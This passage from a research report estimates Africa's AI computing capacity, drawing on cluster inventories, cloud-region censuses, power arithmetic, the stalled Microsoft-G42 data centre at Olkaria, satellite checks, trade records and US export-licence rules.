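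*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United Nations Development Programme backs AI computing nodes in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa through timbuktoo, its programme for African start-ups. According to iAfrica, three commercial providers also began offering local AI computing in 2026: Open Access Data Centres (OADC), UniCloud in Nigeria and Atlancis in Kenya. A company can offer AI computing with a single server, so these offers are weak evidence of large clusters.

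Local computing was scarce in Kenya in 2025. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that the start-ups Qhala and Amini worked at night, when renting overseas computing was cheaper. It also reports that Huawei was trying to fit its own chips into existing African data centres. An inventory that searches only for Nvidia's product names would miss those chips.

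| Cluster | Chip model | Number | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | Nvidia H200 | About 2,000 | Running by June 2026 | TOP500, Bannier |
| Cassava, rest of the five-country plan | Undisclosed | About 10,000 | Planned; purchase claimed in November 2025 but unconfirmed | Brainstorm, ITWeb |
| Cassava, growth to 40,000 | Undisclosed | About 28,000 more | Hoped for by 2030 | Bannier |
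| Cassava and Vodafone, Egypt | Nvidia, model undisclosed | Undisclosed | Reported as launched, September 2026 | iAfrica |
| Altron, South Africa | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Live since October 2025 | ITWeb |
| Toubkal, Morocco | Nvidia A100 and H100 | Undisclosed | Running; installation date of GPUs undisclosed | OwnYourAI |
| UN-backed nodes in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa | No public figure found | No public figure found | Unclear | Syed and colleagues |
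| OADC, UniCloud and Atlancis | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | On offer in 2026 | iAfrica |

Only one row has both a chip model and a number of running chips. Adding up the "number" column would give 40,000 GPUs, but 95% of them are not known to be running.

### The Oxford census of cloud regions

The big cloud companies do not publish how many AI chips they have in each region, but they do show customers which types are available to rent there. For their Oxford census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues collected this information in October 2023 from the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed 187 cloud regions in 39 countries and recorded whether each offered any of five Nvidia GPUs. They found three of the five on offer, the H100 (2023), the A100 (2020) and the V100 (2017).

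Countries with the H100 or A100 went into the census's "Compute North", those with only the V100 into its "Compute South", and those with no GPUs on offer into its "Compute Desert".

South Africa was the only African country with any cloud regions. It had three, one of which offered GPUs, and those were V100s. That put South Africa in the Compute South and the rest of the continent in the Compute Desert.

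Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu updated the census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European cloud companies. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. ITPro reports that those 132 were in 33 countries, and The Decoder says 32. The correct number is probably 33, which matches the sum of ITPro's counts of 24 countries with hardware for training and nine with hardware only for inference.

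South Africa was still the only African country with AI chips in these companies' regions, but it now had four such regions. iAfrica reported that two had chips suitable for training and two had chips only for inference, and that American companies ran three of the regions and a Chinese company ran the other. This would move South Africa into the Compute North under the 2023 test. iAfrica calls the four regions "AI-focused data centres", which is misleading because a region counts in the census if customers can rent a single suitable type of chip there, even if nearly all its servers do ordinary work.

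The census's main weakness is that it does not count chips. South Africa has 3% of the world's AI-capable regions (4 of 132), but its share of the chips could be different. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would give a number for any region. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

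The census also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and small local cloud companies, so Morocco would count as a Compute Desert even with A100s and H100s in Benguerir, and Cassava's 2,000 GPUs would not affect South Africa's result. The first edition left out chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

The OECD's *AI compute* page has more recent data, collected with an automated version of the method. Its software queries the cloud companies' systems for the chips available in each availability zone, a smaller unit than a region, and updates the results regularly. It does not yet cover Huawei, and it still gives no quantities. It grades each zone by its best chip. The top grade, "capable of training", includes the L40S, a much less powerful chip than the H200, so a zone with that grade may be of no use to a frontier developer.

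### Africa's share of the world's AI chips

Calculating Africa's share of the world's AI chips requires a common unit and a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. The 16 million figure is the better denominator for Africa's share of running chips.

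The Cape Town chips are H200s, which count as one H100-equivalent each. The model is unknown for the rest of the 12,000 chips, and it greatly affects their total in H100-equivalents. The table uses Nvidia's peak figures for 8-bit operations, which put an A100 at 0.315 H100-equivalents and a B200, the generation after the H200, at about 2.27.

| If every chip is a... | 2,000 GPUs | Share of 16 million | 12,000 GPUs | Share of 16 million |
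|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 630 H100-equivalents | 0.004% | 3,800 H100-equivalents | 0.02% |
| H200 | 2,000 | 0.013% | 12,000 | 0.075% |
| B200 | 4,500 | 0.03% | 27,000 | 0.17% |

The H200 row applies to the chips now running, so Cape Town has about one part in 8,000 of the world's AI computing power. If Cassava uses B200s for the rest of its planned chips, the total would be about 24,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.15%. Both shares are too high for late 2026, because the world total used here is a year old and has since grown quickly. The 12,000 chips will also take several years to install, and their share will halve if the world total doubles in that time.

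Africa's total share of the world's AI chips depends on how many are in the South African cloud regions, which is unknown. To match its 0.6% share of data-centre capacity, the continent would need about 96,000 H100-equivalents, 48 times what Cassava has in Cape Town. The 94,000 beyond Cassava's would need about 137 MW of IT load if they were H200s, or about 85 MW if they were B200s. That is between a third and two thirds of all the capacity that hyperscalers own or rent in South Africa. It seems unlikely that they have given that much of it to AI chips, so Africa's share of the chips is probably well below its share of data-centre capacity.

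### Would 40,000 GPUs need over 100 MW?

Chislett said that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 MW of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's method for converting chips into power, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes, gives a way to test this:

IT load = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is the server's maximum draw divided by the number of GPUs inside. The factor of 1.14 covers the networking, storage and other computers that a cluster needs. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to Syed and colleagues, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU. The H200 has the same power rating as the H100, so the same figure should do for both. For 40,000 H200s:

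40,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 58 MW

Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kW, which brings the IT load to about 82 MW. Both figures are below 100 MW, but they exclude cooling and losses in the power equipment.

| Chip | IT load | Total facility power at a PUE of 1.4 | At Africa's average PUE of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H200s | 58 MW | 81 MW | 97 MW |
| 40,000 B200s | 82 MW | 114 MW | 136 MW |

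Chislett's figure is about right if he meant total facility power and the new chips are B200s or similar, as is likely for purchases up to 2030. If he meant IT load, the figure is too high for either chip. He may also have allowed for spare capacity, since operators do not like to run a site at its limit.

The formula gives the power a site should be able to supply, and actual use is usually lower. The Singapore H200 cluster drew 1,658 kilowatts during its benchmark run. The same core arithmetic gives it 1,536 GPUs, which works out to about 1.08 kilowatts per GPU, a quarter less than the formula's 1.45. For Cape Town, the two figures give an IT load of 2.1 to 2.9 MW. That is less than a single phase of many ordinary data centres needs, although the cluster ranked 36th in the world.

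The same formula gives the maximum number of chips that an advertised power capacity can support. If the 20 MW that Cassava has available in Johannesburg is all IT load, it could support about 13,800 H200s or 9,800 B200s. Cassava could fit most of its five-country plan into that one site, so power capacity is unlikely to be limiting the plan. Suleman listed money and competing priorities, as well as capacity, as constraints on Johannesburg.

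## Checking whether announced projects get built

The Africa Data Centres Association counts 656 MW of data-centre capacity as planned, but none of it can run a frontier model until someone builds and equips it. The best-known African project announced in recent years is a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, planned at Olkaria in Kenya. More than two years after the announcement, construction had not started.

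### From announcement to working service

A project has to get through about eight stages, and their order can vary. For example, a builder may clear land before it has a power contract, so each stage needs its own evidence.

| Stage | Good evidence | What the public can usually see in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A named plot with a lease or title | Landowners' statements |
| Permits | Planning, environmental and generator permits | Varies, since not every local authority publishes permits online |
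| Power supply | A signed supply contract or a grid connection | Some regulators' reports |
| Finance | Signed loans, or money already spent | Disclosures by lenders and shareholders, where they exist |
| Committed customer | A contract to pay for capacity | Rarely more than press reports |
| Construction | Cleared land, foundations, steel, a roof | Satellite images, some of them free |
| Equipment | Cooling units, generators and a substation outside, chips inside | Satellite images for the outside, benchmark results for the chips |
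| Service on sale | Customers can order the service at that location | Cloud companies' lists of regions |

The last three stages are the easiest to check from abroad. Finance and customers are the hardest, because the contracts are usually private.

Kenya's public records on power are fairly good. The energy regulator EPRA's *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) lists the power purchase agreements that EPRA approved in the second half of 2025. The five agreements covered a gas turbine, a small hydroelectric plant and three solar projects, and none was for a data centre. This is only weak evidence against a supply deal, since a data centre that bought electricity from the national utility might not appear on the list.

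### The Olkaria project

Olkaria, about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, is a geothermal field where power stations run on underground steam. The idea of building a very large data centre there predates the Microsoft announcement. In March 2024 the Emirati and Kenyan governments signed an investment memorandum that included up to 1 GW of data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya*. That month, G42 agreed with a Kenyan company, EcoCloud, to build a 1 GW site at Olkaria.

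Microsoft and G42 announced their plan in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. G42 would build the data centre, and Microsoft would use it for a new East African region of its Azure cloud. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site would start at 100 MW and might eventually reach 1 GW.

The official announcement promised less than many headlines did. G42 said the parties would sign a letter of intent and that it would "lead the arrangement" of an initial $1 billion, which is different from having the money. The cloud region was due 24 months after the parties signed "definitive agreements", so the widely reported deadline of May 2026 would hold only if they signed almost immediately. Ruto later said "we signed the contract", but the letter of intent appears to be the only signed document on the public record.

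The $1 billion budget was also small for the advertised size, and could never have paid for the full gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, with $12 billion for land and construction and $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, 100 MW would cost $3.8 billion, and $1 billion would pay for about 26 MW. An ordinary cloud site with few AI chips would cost less, and $1 billion might nearly cover a 100 MW building without its computers. But the budget was also supposed to pay for internet connections, an innovation lab, training courses and a Swahili language model.

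The project then stalled. In 2025 Kenya's technology ministry wrote a concept note to unlock government funding, but the National Treasury did not approve it, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). At a meeting with Microsoft executives that August, it became clear that the site would not open on time. A reporter who visited the following month found untouched land and no construction workers, according to Semafor's *Africa’s forgotten battleground in the US-China tech war* (2025). KenGen, the state-owned power company, had set aside 342 hectares for an industrial park that would include the data centre, but the project apparently had no signed finance and no committed customer.

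NDTV reported that John Tanui, principal secretary at the Ministry of Information, said in May 2026 that the project was "not failed or withdrawn". He added that its scale and structure still needed work. Some coverage went beyond the facts, including a Khusoko article that called the project shelved. In September, Whitehead reported in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) that the data centre was still unbuilt and that Microsoft had not said whether it would proceed. There appears to have been no public news of a start or cancellation since then.

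Even if Microsoft and G42 had finished the site on time, its link to frontier AI might have been modest. In their announcement, they promised cloud and AI services, which could mean an inference link or only an access link, and did not mention training frontier models in Kenya. G42 had already begun training the Swahili model on computers in the United States. Any link from Olkaria to frontier AI is "announced only".

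### How much of Kenya's power it would use

Ruto has said several times that Kenya would have to switch off half the country to run the data centre. In Doha in November 2025, he compared a requirement of 1,000 MW with a national figure of 2,300 MW, according to The Mount Kenya Times. His remark therefore applies to the full project, not the first phase, which needs 100 MW.

Kenya's grid had 3,193 MW of installed capacity in December 2025, according to EPRA. Thubron reports in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center* that peak demand reached 2,444 MW in January 2026 and that Olkaria generates about 950 MW. Radio Generation's *Kenya power demand hits five-year high as peak load tops 2,500MW* gives total generation of 15,693 gigawatt-hours for the year to June 2026, an average of 1,791 MW (15,693,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours).

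| Compared with | First phase (100 MW) | Full project (1,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed grid capacity (3,193 MW) | 3% | 31% |
| Peak demand (2,444 MW) | 4% | 41% |
| Average generation (1,791 MW) | 6% | 56% |
| Olkaria's output (about 950 MW) | 11% | 105% |

The full project would use about half the country's electricity generation if it ran at full power all year, so the "half the country" remark is fair in that case. AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, which would put the project's share between a third and 45%. The remark overstates the first phase's share by about a factor of ten.

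The 950 MW figure for Olkaria is probably a little high. EPRA gives 940 MW for all the geothermal plants on Kenya's grid at the end of 2025, and at least one of those is at another field, Menengai. According to The Standard's *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid*, two more plants at Menengai have since added 70 MW, bringing the national total to just over 1,000 MW. The full project would need nearly all of that capacity.

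It is also unclear from these figures whether the 100 MW is IT load or total facility power. If it is IT load, cooling and other overheads could bring the first phase's total power to 120–140 MW.

Even the first phase would add to a real problem in the evenings. Kenya's demand peaks between 7 and 9 p.m., when solar plants produce nothing. The grid's effective capacity, meaning what its plants can actually deliver, was 3,082 MW in December 2025. Taking away solar and wind gives the capacity available on a windless evening:

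3,082 − 210 (solar) − 426 (wind) = 2,446 MW

Peak demand that month was 2,439 MW, so there was almost no spare capacity without wind. Demand rose to a record 2,559 MW in July 2026, as Kamau reported in *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts*. The national utility, Kenya Power, now wants another 360–500 MW to cover the evening shortfall. A 100 MW data centre would increase that need by about 20–28%.

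Kenya has spare geothermal power at night. Plants had to cut their output by 245 gigawatt-hours in the second half of 2025, almost all of it geothermal. Khusoko treats earlier cuts of this kind as evidence that Kenya lacks the power lines to move electricity out of Olkaria. But EPRA attributes the cuts to low demand between midnight and 5 a.m., and they fell by half as night-time demand grew. A data centre next to the power stations would be a good customer for the surplus, but by December the surplus averaged only about 99 MW over those five hours (15,335 MWh ÷ 155 hours), and the data centre would need power for the other 19 hours too.

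Unreliable power is a smaller obstacle to large data centres than national outage figures imply. The average Kenyan customer lost power for about eight hours a month in late 2025. Much of that lost time probably comes from problems on local distribution lines, which a large site with its own high-voltage connection would avoid. The site would also have backup generators.

### Power shortage or payment guarantee

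Ruto blames the delay on power, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, attributes it to a disagreement over payment guarantees. Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year. The government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down.

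The payment dispute better explains why the first phase has not started. A shortage of power would be a good reason to postpone the full gigawatt, but Kenya could probably have found 100 MW with some planning. The dispute also fits what Semafor reported eight months earlier, when two people with direct knowledge said the partners were still looking for a business rationale and a sustainable way to finance the site. It was unclear who would use it apart from the Kenyan government.

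The timing of Ruto's explanation is also odd, because he says he learned of the 1,000 MW requirement only after he returned from Washington, but his government had signed the memorandum for up to 1,000 MW two months before the trip. Whitehead reports that the requirement rose from 60 MW to 1,000 MW, which might account for some of the surprise. The story was also politically useful to Ruto, who was arguing for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure and for raising Kenya's generating capacity to 10,000 MW by 2030. Tolomia (2026) reports in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* that Ruto's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, later said the president had been drawing attention to the energy problem and had not meant that the project was off.

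The evidence for the payment dispute comes from anonymous sources, which weakens it. Microsoft and G42 declined to comment. The size of the guarantee is not public, but it could have been large. Electricity alone for running 100 MW all year would cost about $118 million at Kenya's December 2025 tariff for customers on the highest-voltage lines, which was about 13 US cents per kilowatt-hour. G42 might have negotiated a lower price with KenGen, but the computers, staff and financing would cost extra.

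The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* describes the request as unusual for a hyperscaler and suggests that Microsoft made it because Kenya's private market was too small to support the site. That is plausible, but the article doesn't give a source for Microsoft's reasoning. Kenya is also wary of making much the same promise about electricity as Microsoft wanted for computing. In its search for new supply, Kenya Power is refusing "take-or-pay" terms, which would require it to pay for power even if it didn't use it.

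The two problems are connected, since a larger site needs both more power and more guaranteed income. A shortage of power can also drive a customer away. Microsoft was the only company that had publicly committed to using a planned AI data centre in Loughton, England, and it withdrew after the grid operator said power would not be available until 2030. The Guardian attributed the withdrawal to the grid, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is no longer involved in a planned UK AI data center*.

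Diplomacy probably explains why the project was announced before it had a business case. A financier who took part in the talks told Semafor that the Emirati government had been trying to give the United States something to make up for its own earlier dealings with the Chinese company Huawei. American interest then moved to much larger projects in the Gulf and Europe.

Even with enough power, the first phase of the Olkaria project would still have lacked a customer willing to commit. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) treats Olkaria as a sign of the gap between data-centre ambitions and grid capacity across Africa, which is reasonable for gigawatt projects.

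### How a data centre looks from above

Satellite images can independently confirm whether construction has started. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to see cleared land and large buildings. Identifying equipment requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 to 50 centimetres.

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are boxes topped with fans, found on the roof or around the building. Backup generators are plain rectangular boxes in rows along the walls, sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation is usually a grey yard full of transformers and cables, but in hot countries it may be indoors.

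Air-quality permits can provide details that the images miss. A data centre normally needs one because its backup generators burn diesel, and the permit lists their number and size. If a permit allows 50 generators of 2.5 MW each, the finished site may need up to about 125 MW. But some sites use much more power than their backup generators can supply, so the permit needs checking against other evidence.

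The cooling units give an estimate of the site's computing power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT load × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because lights and power equipment also produce some heat. A statistical model estimates each unit's capacity from its type, size and fans.

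At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed the capacity in gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. With an assumed overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT load would be about 191 MW and the total facility power about 230 MW.

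Most estimates are less accurate than that. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's figure. In checks against other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, though Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT load is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the Omaha example, that means a range of 137 to 268 MW.

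Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

### A test at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well images can check a company's claims. One case was a 100 MW data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with Khazna's announcements.

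The first claim was Khazna's announcement on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported it, showing disturbed ground inside the site's outline.

Images of the site did not support Khazna's later claim, on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Later images showed concrete slabs being laid in May and June, and steelwork only approaching completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges.

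The opening date was also wrong. Khazna had promised to open the site within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion. In April 2025 it moved the opening of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

This was a fairly easy test, because the site was large, its location was known and there were plenty of images. But it shows that even a company that is really building can be far too optimistic about its progress. The study recommends following a site through clearing, foundations, steel, roofing, outer walls and outdoor equipment. At Olkaria, clearing had not begun when Semafor visited.

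### Small sites and existing buildings

The method works best for sites of at least 50–100 MW, and few African data centres are that large. Teraco's two biggest buildings only just reach that size, and the average site outside South Africa is far smaller. A small data centre may occupy part of an office block, with cooling equipment that looks much like any other building's.

Chips in an existing data centre are even harder to find. Cassava's cluster in Cape Town needs only about 2 to 3 MW. If it is in Africa Data Centres' 11.5 MW building there, an estimate of the building's power from its cooling units could reasonably be anywhere from 8 to 16 MW, a range too wide to reveal the cluster. The cooling units would also look the same if the building were full of bank servers. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

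Where permits are not online, analysts lack their best source on future phases. Satellite images show what a company has started, but not how many more buildings it has permission to add. Clouds also leave gaps in the images in some regions, and recent high-resolution images can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Having someone visit the site may be cheaper. Semafor's reporter established the state of the Olkaria site in one visit.

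Heat-sensing satellites may eventually help show whether a finished building is in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but its images could not show which chips are inside or who rents them.

### Other announced projects

Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telephone company Airtel Africa, broke ground on a 44 MW data centre in Tatu City, near Nairobi, Kenya, in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. It needs less than half as much power as Olkaria's first phase. Khusoko describes it as tied to existing business demand, and there is no public evidence yet that it has AI chips installed or a frontier AI customer. The project is slightly below the usual size for satellite tracking, but a new building should still be visible in the images.

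**EcoCloud, Kenya.** The government is also discussing a separate 60 MW site with EcoCloud, G42's original partner at Olkaria. These are only talks.

**Mombasa, Kenya.** Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, proposes to power a data centre without using the grid. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a $1.5 billion data centre, but The Standard's *Greek's Amaco partners with US firm for planned Kenya data centre* gives $1.5 billion as the cost of the power system that would supply it. If that is right, the computers would need separate funding. The American manufacturer GE Vernova is to supply gas turbines for a floating power station. In September 2026, Amaco was still choosing between two locations and looking for customers to sign long-term power contracts. It estimated potential demand of 75 MW from heavy industry and another 75–100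 MW from data centres. With no chosen site or named data-centre customer, the project is in some respects at an earlier stage than Olkaria was.

**Microsoft in South Africa.** Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in April 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, said the money would go towards land, power and water for future sites and more capacity in existing ones. The expansion is much more credible than the Olkaria plan because Microsoft already has customers and working cloud regions in the country. It is also small, since at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt the whole sum would pay for less than 9 MW of AI data centre, and some of it is for land. New servers inside existing buildings would not show up in satellite images, so the best evidence of them would be new types of chip on Microsoft's list for its South African regions.

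**Egypt and Morocco.** The first building that Cassava, Vodafone and Elsewedy Electric plan in Egypt, at 20 MW, is also small for the satellite method, so a power connection and a service on sale would be better signs of progress. Morocco's plans matter more because they make up a large share of Africa's planned capacity. A Moroccan site of several hundred megawatts would be easy to track by satellite once work began. Free images would show the cleared land, and sharper ones would show the substation and cooling units long before anyone could rent a chip there.

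## Following chips into Africa through trade records and export rules

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a data centre, but there may be a record of the chips entering the country. No African country makes leading AI chips, so any on the continent must have been imported. Most governments publish import and export totals, and the United States controls who may buy the most powerful chips. Trade records and export rules could in principle reveal clusters that nobody has announced.

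Trade records and export rules reveal little about which chips reach Africa, because published trade figures lump AI servers together with ordinary computers and the details of US export licences are confidential. But the export rules do limit which African countries can get the chips and, since November 2026, which companies an African data centre can rent them to. Shipping advanced chips to Egypt requires a US licence, while shipping them to South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria or Morocco generally does not.

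### From a Taiwanese factory to an African data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of this manufacturing and memory went to each leading chip designer in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. These estimates help to show how many chips Nvidia could have had made, but not where the chips went.

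Next, a manufacturer builds the chips into servers. It sells them to the African operator directly or through a distributor, who may keep stock in a third country. The operator then clears the servers through customs.

Trade statistics record goods only when they cross a border. Chips made in Taiwan and built into servers there don't appear until the servers are exported. If the servers are built in Mexico instead, Taiwan records an export of chips and Mexico later records an export of servers. The statistics also don't show who pays. A British company could order servers from an American firm for delivery from Taiwan to Cape Town, and the figures would show only goods moving from Taiwan to South Africa.

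This can make the chip trade look strange. South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025).

The importer's declaration describes each shipment in some detail, but customs authorities usually keep declarations private. They publish totals by product, partner country and month or year.

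### What the customs codes cover

Nearly every country sorts traded goods with the Harmonized System (HS), whose six-digit codes have the same meaning everywhere. None of the codes is specific to AI, but four cover most of the relevant hardware.

| HS code | What it covers | AI goods likely to be in it | Ordinary goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Web servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
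| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some GPU boards | Ordinary graphics cards and adapters |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | GPU modules, server boards | Memory sticks, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Unmounted AI chips | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |

African data centres buy finished servers, so the first trade code to check is 8471.50. Code 8542.31 is more useful for countries whose factories put chips into other products.

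OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) shows how much the choice of customs code matters. It uses 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, and finds global imports in 2023 of $304 billion for chips and $35 billion for servers. Much of the chip total must be for chips unrelated to AI. The server total probably misses many complete servers, which are normally classified under 8471.50. The data also end in 2023, before Cassava's cluster in Cape Town existed.

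Some importers use the wrong code on purpose. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as ordinary computer components (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The chips inside were worth about $13 million, or roughly $180,000 per server.

Analysts may be able to use that price to separate AI servers from other computers, at least if importers declare them honestly. Many customs authorities publish both the number and the value of imported items, and an ordinary server or desktop computer costs far less than $180,000. Suppose a country normally imports 2,000 such machines a month at an average of $5,000. If 248 AI servers at $180,000 arrive in the same month, the average price rises to about $24,300, nearly five times the usual level. Twenty AI servers would raise it to only about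 $6,700, and an analyst could easily attribute that increase to slightly better ordinary machines.

### Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips ended up

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, is an open database that combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. It needs the production figures because a chip that China makes and uses at home never appears in trade data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

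Epoch AI's summary has no figure for any African country, and the two shares leave only about 18% for everyone else. Even a separate figure for South Africa would need to be read with caution. One percentage point of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000, or 100 times the Cape Town cluster, so an error too small to matter for China could exceed Africa's total. Smuggling alone adds more uncertainty than that, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

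The explorer also counts chips by location, not by owner. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the American share of 72%, but that figure is based on where chips are located, not who owns them. A GPU in Amazon's Cape Town region counts toward South Africa's total by location and Amazon's by ownership.

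### Comparing exporters' and importers' figures

Most shipments appear in trade statistics twice, once as an export and once as an import. Comparing the two records, a method called mirror statistics, can reveal goods that one side failed to record or recorded differently.

Epoch AI compared trade records from Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some gap is normal, because countries usually include freight and insurance in import values but not in export values. Adding a generous 10% for these costs would raise Malaysia's figure to $0.66 billion and still leave over $3.1 billion unexplained.

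Epoch AI concluded that the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China. Smuggled chips can still appear in Chinese statistics. The offence is against American rules, so a Chinese importer has much less reason to hide the chips than a Malaysian exporter does.

A gap of this size deserves investigation but doesn't prove smuggling, because gaps like this can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory ships servers to Singapore and a dealer there sells them on to China, China may count them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counts them as exports to Singapore. The two sides may also use different customs codes, or one may record a December shipment in January.

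### Trying the method on South Africa and Egypt

There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for servers going to South Africa or Egypt. South Africa would be a good place to start, because the comparison could look for the servers in Cassava's cluster.

The cluster has about 248 servers. At $180,000 each, as in the Malaysian seizure, they would have cost about $45 million. Cassava's budget of $60,000 per GPU implies about $119 million, but that includes supporting infrastructure. The shipment should therefore appear in the trade statistics at a value between those two figures, probably spread over several months between early 2025 and June 2026.

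Taiwan's export figures are probably the best to use because they are detailed enough to show sudden changes. In March 2025, for example, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The whole Cape Town cluster would have cost 2–6% of that month's total, but it could still stand out in Taiwan's much smaller trade with South Africa.

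An analyst would compare Taiwan's monthly exports to South Africa under code 8471.50 with South Africa's recorded imports from Taiwan. A jump in both would support the account of a large delivery. A jump only in the South African figures would suggest that the servers came through a third country, such as the United Arab Emirates. If only Taiwan's figures rose, the importer may have used another code, or the servers may have gone on to another country. If neither rose, the servers might have come from Mexico or the United States, so the analyst would need to check those countries as well.

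If the method cannot find 2,000 GPUs that are known to be in Cape Town, finding none in Nairobi would be weak evidence that Nairobi has none.

Egypt would be harder, because there is no published GPU count to tell us how large a shipment to look for. A small installation of 20 servers would cost about $3.6 million at the Malaysian price and could easily go unnoticed among ordinary computer imports. But the United States requires a licence for advanced chips going to Egypt, so licensing is another possible source of evidence.

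### Which African countries need a US licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan, and they still apply when someone re-exports the chips from one foreign country to another.

BIS's country Group D is for countries that raise particular concerns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Sending advanced AI chips to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence. This requirement dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect in November 2023 and extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

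Only nine African countries appear anywhere in Group D of the official list, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Eight of them are under a US arms embargo (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

| African countries | Group | Licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe | D:5 (Libya is in other D groups too) | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |
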